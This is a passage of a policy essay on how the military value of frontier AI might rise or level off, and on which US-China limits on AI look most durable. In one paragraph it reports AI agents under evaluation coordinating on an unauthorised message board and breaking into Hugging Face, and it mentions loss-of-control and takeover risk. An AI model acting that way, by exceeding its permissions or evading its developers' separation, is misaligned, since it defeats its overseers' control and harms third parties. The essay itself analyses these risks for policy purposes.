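The people who turn these documents into ratings should not know what happened to the treaty. This is difficult with famous weapons, because anyone who reads about poison gas knows that states banned it. Researchers could remove names and dates, describe only what the weapon does and ask several people to rate it separately. A different group would judge whether the limit held, using a definition of success fixed in advance. Researchers would also have to rate verification, stigma and the balance of power in the same way,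 or utility would seem to be the best explanation only because nobody had measured the others.

The list of cases should include proposals that never became treaties and weapons that states abandoned before building them, though the records for many of these will be poor. Recording estimates now for limits that states are still negotiating would avoid most hindsight problems, because nobody yet knows the outcome. But it could take decades, and perhaps a war, to find out which of those limits hold.

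## How military returns to frontier AI might rise or level off

Nobody yet knows whether states will limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so hindsight can't bias estimates of its military value. But people who say that returns to AI are rising or levelling off often conflate three questions that can have different answers: how much capability a developer gets from more computing power, how much military effect an armed force gets from more capability, and how much advantage over a rival that effect gives it.

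### From chips to military advantage

Suppose a state trains a model to find a rival's 100 mobile nuclear launchers in satellite images, and destroys every launcher the model finds. The rival then fires the rest. The first eight surviving launchers can destroy half of the state's industry, the next eight can destroy half of what remains, and so on.

| Chips used | Launchers found and destroyed | Launchers left | Share of industry they could destroy |
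|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 76 | 24 | 88% |
| 3,000 | 92 | 8 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Each extra thousand chips lets the state find fewer additional launchers than the last (24, then 16, then 8), so the returns in capability diminish. But the same three additions save about 11, 38 and 50 per cent of its industry respectively, so its advantage over the rival grows with every step.

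A bottleneck between capability and military effect can cancel all this. If the state has only enough missiles to destroy 60 of 100 enemy launchers, at least 40 survive however good the AI model is, and those 40 can destroy 97 per cent of the state's industry. Going from 1,000 chips to 4,000 then saves less than 2 per cent of that industry.

AI capability could keep rising steadily even if each chip adds less than the last, because total computing capacity is growing so quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is a tenfold increase in just under two years.

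### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for rising returns rests largely on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss how this loop could lead to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call it "a way to fast-track all future military innovation".

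They distinguish two kinds of decisive lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyber weapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by building effective missile defences, and its rivals would then be at its mercy.

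Whether the feedback loop accelerates progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first advance takes a year, and every advance doubles the speed of research. If each advance needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, progress accelerates, with the second advance taking nine months and the third just under seven. If each needs three times as much, progress slows even though AI is still speeding up the research, with the second taking 18 months and the third 27.

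The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

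Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and war is an extreme case of such work.

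*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster methods would have to improve to double the overall pace of AI progress. If better methods and more computing power normally contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

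Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. In Cotra's simple model the two matter about equally, so researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of improvement. Under a range of assumptions, she estimates that the required speed-up is between four and nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

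If she is right, returns to research labour diminish steeply, since ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. The loop can still accelerate because AI can add labour much faster than a company can hire people.

Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, is more cautious about what faster coding can achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree. If research needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, the other work limits how much faster coding can help. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time, a model that codes instantly can at most double the number of projects a team completes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He also reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot see METR's reasoning on the most important question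 about the loop.

### The November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

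METR's assessment influenced the new forecasts more than anything else did, so the forecasts add little independent support to that assessment. Several simpler extrapolations, some from Anthropic's own data, date the superhuman researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's work at less than 4 per cent.

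If the new forecasts are right, the capability gained from additional computing power could rise sharply within about a year. The forecasters don't estimate how soon an army could use the resulting AI systems or how much advantage it would gain over a rival with slightly weaker ones.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in a broad assessment of the risks from machine-learning research, part of its October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It found that AI had automated some parts of the research, but people were still involved.

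On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But he did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

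Both statements can be true if AI helps with many steps but people still determine the pace. They are harder to reconcile if "a major factor" means AI made the research much faster overall. The October report probably deserves more weight because it was a formal risk assessment, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a newspaper after releasing four models in five weeks. A company can release models faster without improving them faster. But three of the four models came out after Argon, so the laboratory may have sped up since October.

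### Why returns might level off

A more capable model has no military effect until an armed force uses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations change much more slowly than the technology they adopt. They give the example of electricity, which brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned whole buildings and production lines around it. An army would similarly have to change its training, command structure and equipment to get much from AI.

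In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were those that spread them most widely through their economies. The United States overtook Britain partly by training large numbers of ordinary engineers, although German science was more advanced. Ding is writing about economic power, but the logic applies to armies too. If one army takes five years to adopt a new model and its rival takes three, the rival can field the newer system even if it is a year behind in AI.

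A lead in capability may not last long either. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A government that needs five years to make use of a new capability gains little from a six-month lead.

Fast progress weakens this argument, because a short delay can then mean a large gap. A follower one year behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only a sixteenth if it doubles every three months. Very capable AI might also do some of the planning and training that make adoption slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's history is good evidence about tools that people have to learn to use, but weaker evidence about systems that could do the whole job themselves. Factories, test ranges and shipments of parts would delay even those systems.

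Nuclear weapons may impose a more lasting limit. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND with Perry World House, James Fearon considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. He argues that AGI would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions.

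In the mobile launcher example, finding 92 out of 100 still leaves enough to destroy half of the attacker's industry. Almost all the benefit depends on finding the last few, which the defender will work hardest to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find them anyway. Fearon has the better argument as long as the defender has time to respond, since a leader would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had tested in war. But his argument doesn't rule out subnuclear dominance, which could be valuable enough for a state to refuse limits.

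### Returns that turn negative

An extra unit of most weapons is at worst a waste of money, but more capable AI could leave its owner worse off if the added capability also made losing control of the system more likely.

Suppose a state gains 10 points from each step in capability and would lose 1,000 from a loss of control. If four steps raise the chance of losing control from zero to 0.1, 0.3, 1 and then 3 per cent, they add expected losses of 1, 2, 7 and 20 points. The first three steps are worth taking, but the fourth leaves the state 10 points worse off, even though it brings the same military benefit as the others.

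A state can't avoid this danger by stopping alone because, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the United States might race for superintelligence because it assumes the technology would give a decisive military advantage, but that if this is true, the race is also extremely dangerous. It would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of undermining democracy at home. In their view, states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

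A worked example shows when this is true. Two states each get 0 if both hold back. If one wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If either state loses control, both lose 1,000. A state racing alone has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, and the chance rises to 25 per cent if both race, because they cut corners.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
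| **State holds back** | 0 | −280 |
| **State races** | −120 | −250 |

The figures are the state's average results, assuming that each side has an even chance of winning if both race. The state does best by holding back if its rival does, and by racing if its rival races. But if a state racing alone had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, its average result would be 45, and it would race even against a rival that held back. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever that chance is below about 9 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on leaders believing that the danger is fairly large. A leader who believes in the decisive advantage but not in the danger would have reason to race whatever the rival did.

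In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave leaders a reason to take the danger seriously. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 700 of them cooperated on goals that none could have achieved alone.

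Armies would also value agents that can organise themselves and work around obstacles for days, so this ability can increase both the military benefit and the risk. The break-in shows that a leading developer's precautions can fail on a large scale. But one incident can't show how quickly the danger grows with capability, or whether it already outweighs the benefit.

Specialists disagree about how close that point is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. If Christiano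 is right, the next few steps in capability could have negative returns for every state, including the leader.

### Different uses, different curves

Armed forces would use the same model for many jobs, and the shape of returns may differ from job to job. The shapes in this table are guesses based on how each job works, because there are few public measurements.

| Use | What a better model adds | What limits the benefit | Likely shape |
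|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | More targets, found faster | Munitions and crews | Levels off, unless the state must hit almost every target |
| Logistics | Fewer breakdowns and shortages | Vehicles, roads and ports | Levels off |
| Intelligence | More messages and images understood | What the state can collect, and leaders' attention | Rises at first, then levels off |
| Military research | Better designs, including better AI | Tests and factories | May keep rising |

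An artillery force that can strike 40 targets a day gains a lot from a model that helps it find 40 a day instead of 10. Beyond 40, the model can only help it choose better targets. Logistics has a similar limit. If 70 of an army's 100 trucks are working on a normal day, a model that predicts breakdowns perfectly can add at most 30, and the last few may need parts that the army doesn't have.

Intelligence is different because software can make other assets more valuable. An agency that intercepts 10,000 messages a day but can read only 1,000 gains little from intercepting more. If a model can read them all, each new source becomes worth having. The benefit should level off once the model has extracted most of what the messages contain, or once leaders have more warnings than they can act on. A rival can make this happen sooner by encrypting its messages or planting false ones.

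Returns to frontier AI seem most likely to rise in military research, because a better design tool can improve every other military use. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps with cyber attacks, and one that designs better drones changes what targeting software can do. But a new missile also needs physical tests and a production line, which take years, and AI can shorten these less easily than it can shorten the months of design.

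A government asked to limit its models would have to weigh these uses together. If it thought returns in research were rising, it might refuse a limit even if that limit would hardly weaken its logistics.

### Acting without knowing the shape

Uncertainty alone can push a state to act as if returns were rising. Suppose a government thinks the next step in capability has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 point and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100. The expected value is 10.9 points, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. If the step also added a 2 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss of 20 points would outweigh the gain. The decision therefore depends on two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well, so better evidence about either would be very valuable.

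Governments could collect some of that evidence. They could give the same staff officers last year's model and this year's in two exercises, and compare how many trucks arrived or how many real targets the officers found. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gains for each use were growing or shrinking. It would also measure how much greater AI capability improves military results, which tests of AI systems usually leave out.

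Sharing the results with a rival would be harder. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals' AI can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that racing leads companies and countries to cut corners. States could share more information without going any faster, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

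But openness can also help rivals, as Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A government would worry that disclosure could help a rival's army, and it would have much more to lose than an AI company.

In the meantime, leaders will have to act on their beliefs, and Karl Mueller warns in another chapter that these beliefs matter as much as the facts. A state might attack a rival's AI project because it wrongly expects the project to succeed. Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack: protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival and reward it for holding back. The threat to retaliate is the hardest to make credible, because the victim of sabotage or a cyber attack may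 not be able to prove who was responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour deterrence. They think a state that fears falling behind can discourage a rival's bid for dominance by preparing, and threatening, to sabotage it. To do this, the state must know when a project is about to give its rival a decisive advantage. If the military returns to AI rise suddenly, it may find out too late, and if they level off, it could start a war by sabotaging a system that would have changed little.

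A state can also try to change the shape of its rival's returns. Fixing software flaws makes the next cyber tool less useful, and decoys make the next improvement in targeting less useful. These measures help whether or not AI is about to speed up its own development. In the mobile launcher example, if the defender could keep just 16 launchers hidden from any model, the attacker would still risk losing three-quarters of its industry, however many chips it bought.

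## Which limits on frontier AI the evidence favours

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be. In the autumn of 2026 the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Campaigners, lawyers and arms control specialists have proposed limits that go much further, from a ban on superintelligence to a rule that only a person can order a nuclear launch. The record of arms control for older weapons favours some of these proposals much more than others.

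### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

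The accord has no legal force and doesn't restrict how capable a model can be. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the accord is shallow unless the auditors find problems that the companies would otherwise have ignored.

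Amodei had wanted more, and earlier that month he announced a precautionary slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also cut back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit on both countries might not be achievable.

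### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create the incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Immediately afterwards, Trump said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He also compared fears about AI to "hoaxes".

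The two governments have kept talking. On the eve of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But at the meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American policy is therefore to exchange some information about AI's dangers while refusing to limit its development.

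Chinese officials sound keener on cooperation. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. A Fudan University commentary (2026), written after the leaders' May summit in Beijing, describes the long-term prospects for cooperation as "promising". However, Xi's remarks in Shenzhen included no limit that China would accept on its own models. In September he also proposed a China-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing countries. That would make later limits harder to enforce, because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

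CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports talks but doubts that Beijing would make strong safety commitments or keep them. Neither government has yet tested the other by offering a specific limit on its own development.

### Chip export controls

The United States tries to limit Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. Such export denial shows little about whether the two countries would restrain themselves, but any agreement between them would also have to address chips.

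In December 2025 Trump decided to let China buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, warned that the choice to export American hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls with a new rule. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres and requires licences for exports to five countries from which chips often reach China.

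Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have leaked into China, which is about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it goes next, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

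Chips are still easier to control than encryption programs, because a smuggler has to obtain each chip, ship it and find electricity for it. The controls have probably slowed China down, even though letting a million chips through is a serious failure.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

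An American law would not bind China, so arms control would require a matching commitment from Beijing. Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on superintelligence would be preemptive, since nobody has it yet. But armies that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle or shoot their enemies. Ordinary AI would be a good substitute for superintelligence only if superintelligence added little, and people who want to race for it believe it would add a lot.

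The usual penalties could also fail to deter a breakout. If superintelligence gave the cheat a decisive advantage, its rivals might no longer be able to punish it, so cheating would bring a larger gain and a lower expected penalty.

Cheating would also be hard to detect. Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum, since laboratories have used AI for years to write code and run their chips more efficiently. An inspector would have to find out how much of the research people still did, and would learn a great deal about the laboratory in the process, which puts the ban in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

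A ban makes more sense if superintelligence would endanger its owner. A government that expected to lose control of the system would have no reason to build it, with or without inspectors. But both governments would have to believe this, and governments can disagree about a weapon's value, as Moscow and Washington did about biological weapons. A strong stigma could help by making scientists unwilling to do the work, but no such stigma has taken hold in the White House.

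### A ceiling on computing power

Computing power is easier to observe than capability. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside, and that an agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they used their chips. Future chips might also make it possible to verify how they had been used without revealing how a company trains its models.

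A ceiling could apply to the size of each training run or to a country's total stock of AI chips. Capping training runs costs the economy less, because companies could use the rest of their chips to serve customers, but it leaves a large reserve of chips for a breakout. Suppose the largest permitted run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days. A country with a million chips could switch them all to training and do that much computing in 10 days. If the other side took 30 days to notice, the country would already have done three times the computing allowed for one run. New START had a similar weakness, because it limited deployed warheads but not stored ones.

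Capping the stock of chips would slow a breakout but would restrict banks, hospitals and scientists along with armies. Governments would face the same commercial pressure that helped end the encryption controls. Smuggling would also make the declared totals less believable. A state with 50,000 hidden chips could match the largest permitted training run within 200 days.

Better training methods are the main substitute for more chips. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a training run within the limit can after two years do what once took nine times as many chips. The SALT freeze on launchers had the same problem. A limit on computing power would therefore have to fall regularly to keep capability constant, and each reduction could reopen the argument over how strict the limit should be.

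A high limit on computing power could be stable if the military returns to computing power level off below it. If AI that speeds up AI research makes those returns rise instead, each side will be most tempted to cheat when it reaches the limit. Stigma would probably not deter cheating much, since few people will find a training run shameful for being slightly over the limit.

### A negotiated slowdown

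A slowdown would limit how fast companies improve their models rather than how capable the models eventually become. Its main problem is that the United States is ahead. Suppose the United States has seven units of computing power and China has one. If both freeze, China stays far behind. If both accept a ceiling of three, the United States has to give up four units while China can triple its own. Japan accepted unequal terms in 1922 because it expected to lose an arms race.

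Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to obtain a slowdown on both sides by threatening to throttle Chinese AI. Chip controls are the obvious way to throttle it. Rhodium Group's estimates give an idea of how strong the threat would be. They compare the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 with the total available to Chinese firms.

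| American policy | US lead if Chinese chipmaking struggles | US lead if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking struggles, strict controls more than triple the American lead, so Beijing should concede a lot to avoid them. If it succeeds, they raise the lead only from three times to five times. The threat of strict controls therefore works best on a government that doubts its own chip industry, but Beijing is still strongly committed to self-reliance. The threat also works only if Washington would relax the controls in return for concessions. Many American supporters of strict controls want to keep them whatever China does, which would leave Beijing with nothing to bargain for.

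Both sides would keep their chips and staff under a slowdown, so neither would give up much permanently and both could speed up again quickly. A side that cheated would gain roughly the time it took the other to notice and catch up, and the obvious punishment would be for the other side to resume its own work. Because that punishment matches the gain, the speed of detection matters more than the shape of returns. Computing logs could reveal a large secret training run, but they would be less useful for catching a laboratory that quietly improved its methods. Companies could also save up chips and ideas for when the slowdown ended.

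The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting more modestly, with the two governments using their dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. This would help if they disagree mainly about how dangerous the next models are, but would do little if they agree about the danger and each still expects to win.

### Warning without a ceiling

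Daley examines a bargain in which states would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could make their models as capable as they liked. Laboratories and data centres would have to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run office would compare those records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if the two didn't match.

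Learning of a training run early gives a rival time to prepare. Suppose a run takes six months and the rival needs four months to fix its software and adjust its defences. If the rival learns of the run at the start, it is ready two months before the model is. If it learns only when the model appears, it is exposed for four months.

Under reciprocal warning, each state would give up the secrecy of its largest projects. It could still train smaller models without telling anyone, improve its methods or look for chips that the agreement did not cover. A state that cheated would gain surprise, which Daley thinks states could do without if they expected small leads to be temporary. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn anyone. Reciprocal warning therefore also depends on the shape of returns, but a government would give up less than under a ceiling, because it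 could go ahead with the projects it declared.

Daley warns that solving one monitoring problem can make another worse. Better software could find violations in fewer records, but it could also infer more secrets from them, so states would want to hand over less. Domestic opponents could then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections. He compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

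The new US-China channel is a small step in this direction. It covers incidents, so a government could report that a model had escaped without disclosing that it was about to train a larger one. Going further would mean changing Trump's mind. He said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a person, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). They gave up very little, because if a surprise attack destroyed the government, submarines and surviving officers could retaliate much as an automatic system would. An automatic system could also start a war by mistake. The Soviet Union considered full automation during the Cold War but instead built a system that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

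Compliance with this rule would be very hard to verify, because no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command software, and a person pressing a button may only be confirming what a computer recommends. But a state would gain almost nothing by cheating secretly. It could not deter anyone with a system it denied having, and it would itself bear the risk of an accident. The idea of a machine starting a nuclear war also horrifies people, so stigma would support the rule. The balance of power is no obstacle, since the two leaders agreed to the rule when the United States had far more warheads and a lead in AI.

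Bessent described a much broader understanding in November 2026, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no such agreement.

If the agreement exists, it will be harder to keep, because removing the human is useful on a battlefield. A drone that chooses its own target can keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers an officer who approves 960 targets in an eight-hour shift, with 30 seconds for each.

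### How the four views rate the proposals

| Proposal | Marginal utility | Verification | Stigma | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Fails unless both sides expect it to harm its owner | Poor | Could help, but weak so far | The leader refuses |
| Ceiling on computing power | Holds if returns have levelled off | Fair for large data centres, poor for hidden chips and new methods | Little help | An equal ceiling costs the United States more |
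| Negotiated slowdown | Holds if a few months' lead is worth little | Fair, if detection is quick | Little help | Possible if China expects to do worse without it |
| Reciprocal warning | Holds unless surprise would be decisive | Fair, but exposes secrets | Little help | Possible, since the leader can keep its lead |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Holds | Poor, but cheating gains little | Strong help | No obstacle |

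The rule on nuclear launch has the best prospects, followed by reciprocal warning. A slowdown comes next because each side could resume quickly if the other cheated. A ceiling on computing power would need more inspection and more agreement about relative shares. A ban on superintelligence looks least likely to hold, unless leaders come to fear superintelligence much more.

The limits that look easiest to keep would do the least to reduce the dangers that worry Amodei and Sanders. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons would not stop a model from escaping a laboratory. Reciprocal warning might give governments time to react, but companies could go on training more dangerous models.

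### The case that AI can't be capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject all limits of this kind. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. In their view it is an industrial capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyber attack at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count has changed. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument.)

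Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore one. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and they say the advantage over China in these could last five to ten years.

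They are right that nobody can count capability, which is a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence. But their policy also requires officials to know where the chips are. If smuggling makes a ceiling on computing power unworkable, it weakens export denial too. A treaty would at least require China to declare its chips and admit inspectors. Their argument also has little force against a rule on nuclear launch, which doesn't require counting.

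Their history is also selective. They describe German cheating between the world wars and Soviet violations of later treaties, but not Russia's apparent restraint under New START after it stopped sharing data. Their warning about Atoms for Peace deserves more attention. This 1950s American programme spread civilian nuclear technology, and some of the knowledge ended up in weapons programmes. Sharing methods for testing AI could similarly help a rival build better models, so the two governments will have to choose carefully what they share.

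### Parity, or a bigger lead first

Chris McGuire claims that rivals reach agreement only when they are equal or one expects to lose. This implies that the United States should extend its lead until China gives up the race.

A larger American lead makes China more interested in a deal and the United States less interested. Trump already cites that lead as his reason not to cooperate. Voters could still push Washington towards a deal, as pressure to cut naval spending did in 1922. Rhodium Group notes that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections came amid a growing backlash against data centres.

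Waiting for McGuire's conditions may also take too long. Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would give the United States 12 times China's computing power in 2027, but Beijing might still expect its own chip industry to catch up later. If forecasters are right that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, the most dangerous period could arrive before either condition is met. His argument is stronger against ceilings than against reciprocal warning, which doesn't require either side to accept a fixed share of anything.

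The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her description seems to fit the talks so far.

### Building the ability to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case for restraint in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He describes capability restraint as the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He treats it as one of three things that determine whether people can handle the technology safely, along with progress in making AI safe and skill at judging how dangerous it is.

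If Carlsmith is right, a limit doesn't have to last for decades to be useful. Six months could be enough to fix a fault, but only if researchers already understand it. This partly answers critics who say that China would eventually cheat or that better methods would undermine a ceiling, because a temporary limit can give researchers time to fix such a fault before either happens. That answer doesn't hold if cheating would give China a decisive lead within those six months.

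Governments can also build the means to slow AI development before they agree to use them. The United States could require its data centres to keep tamper-proof records of large training runs and let the outside auditors under the White House accord check them. American officials would learn how often the records missed something and how much they revealed about a company's methods before the United States had to show any to China.
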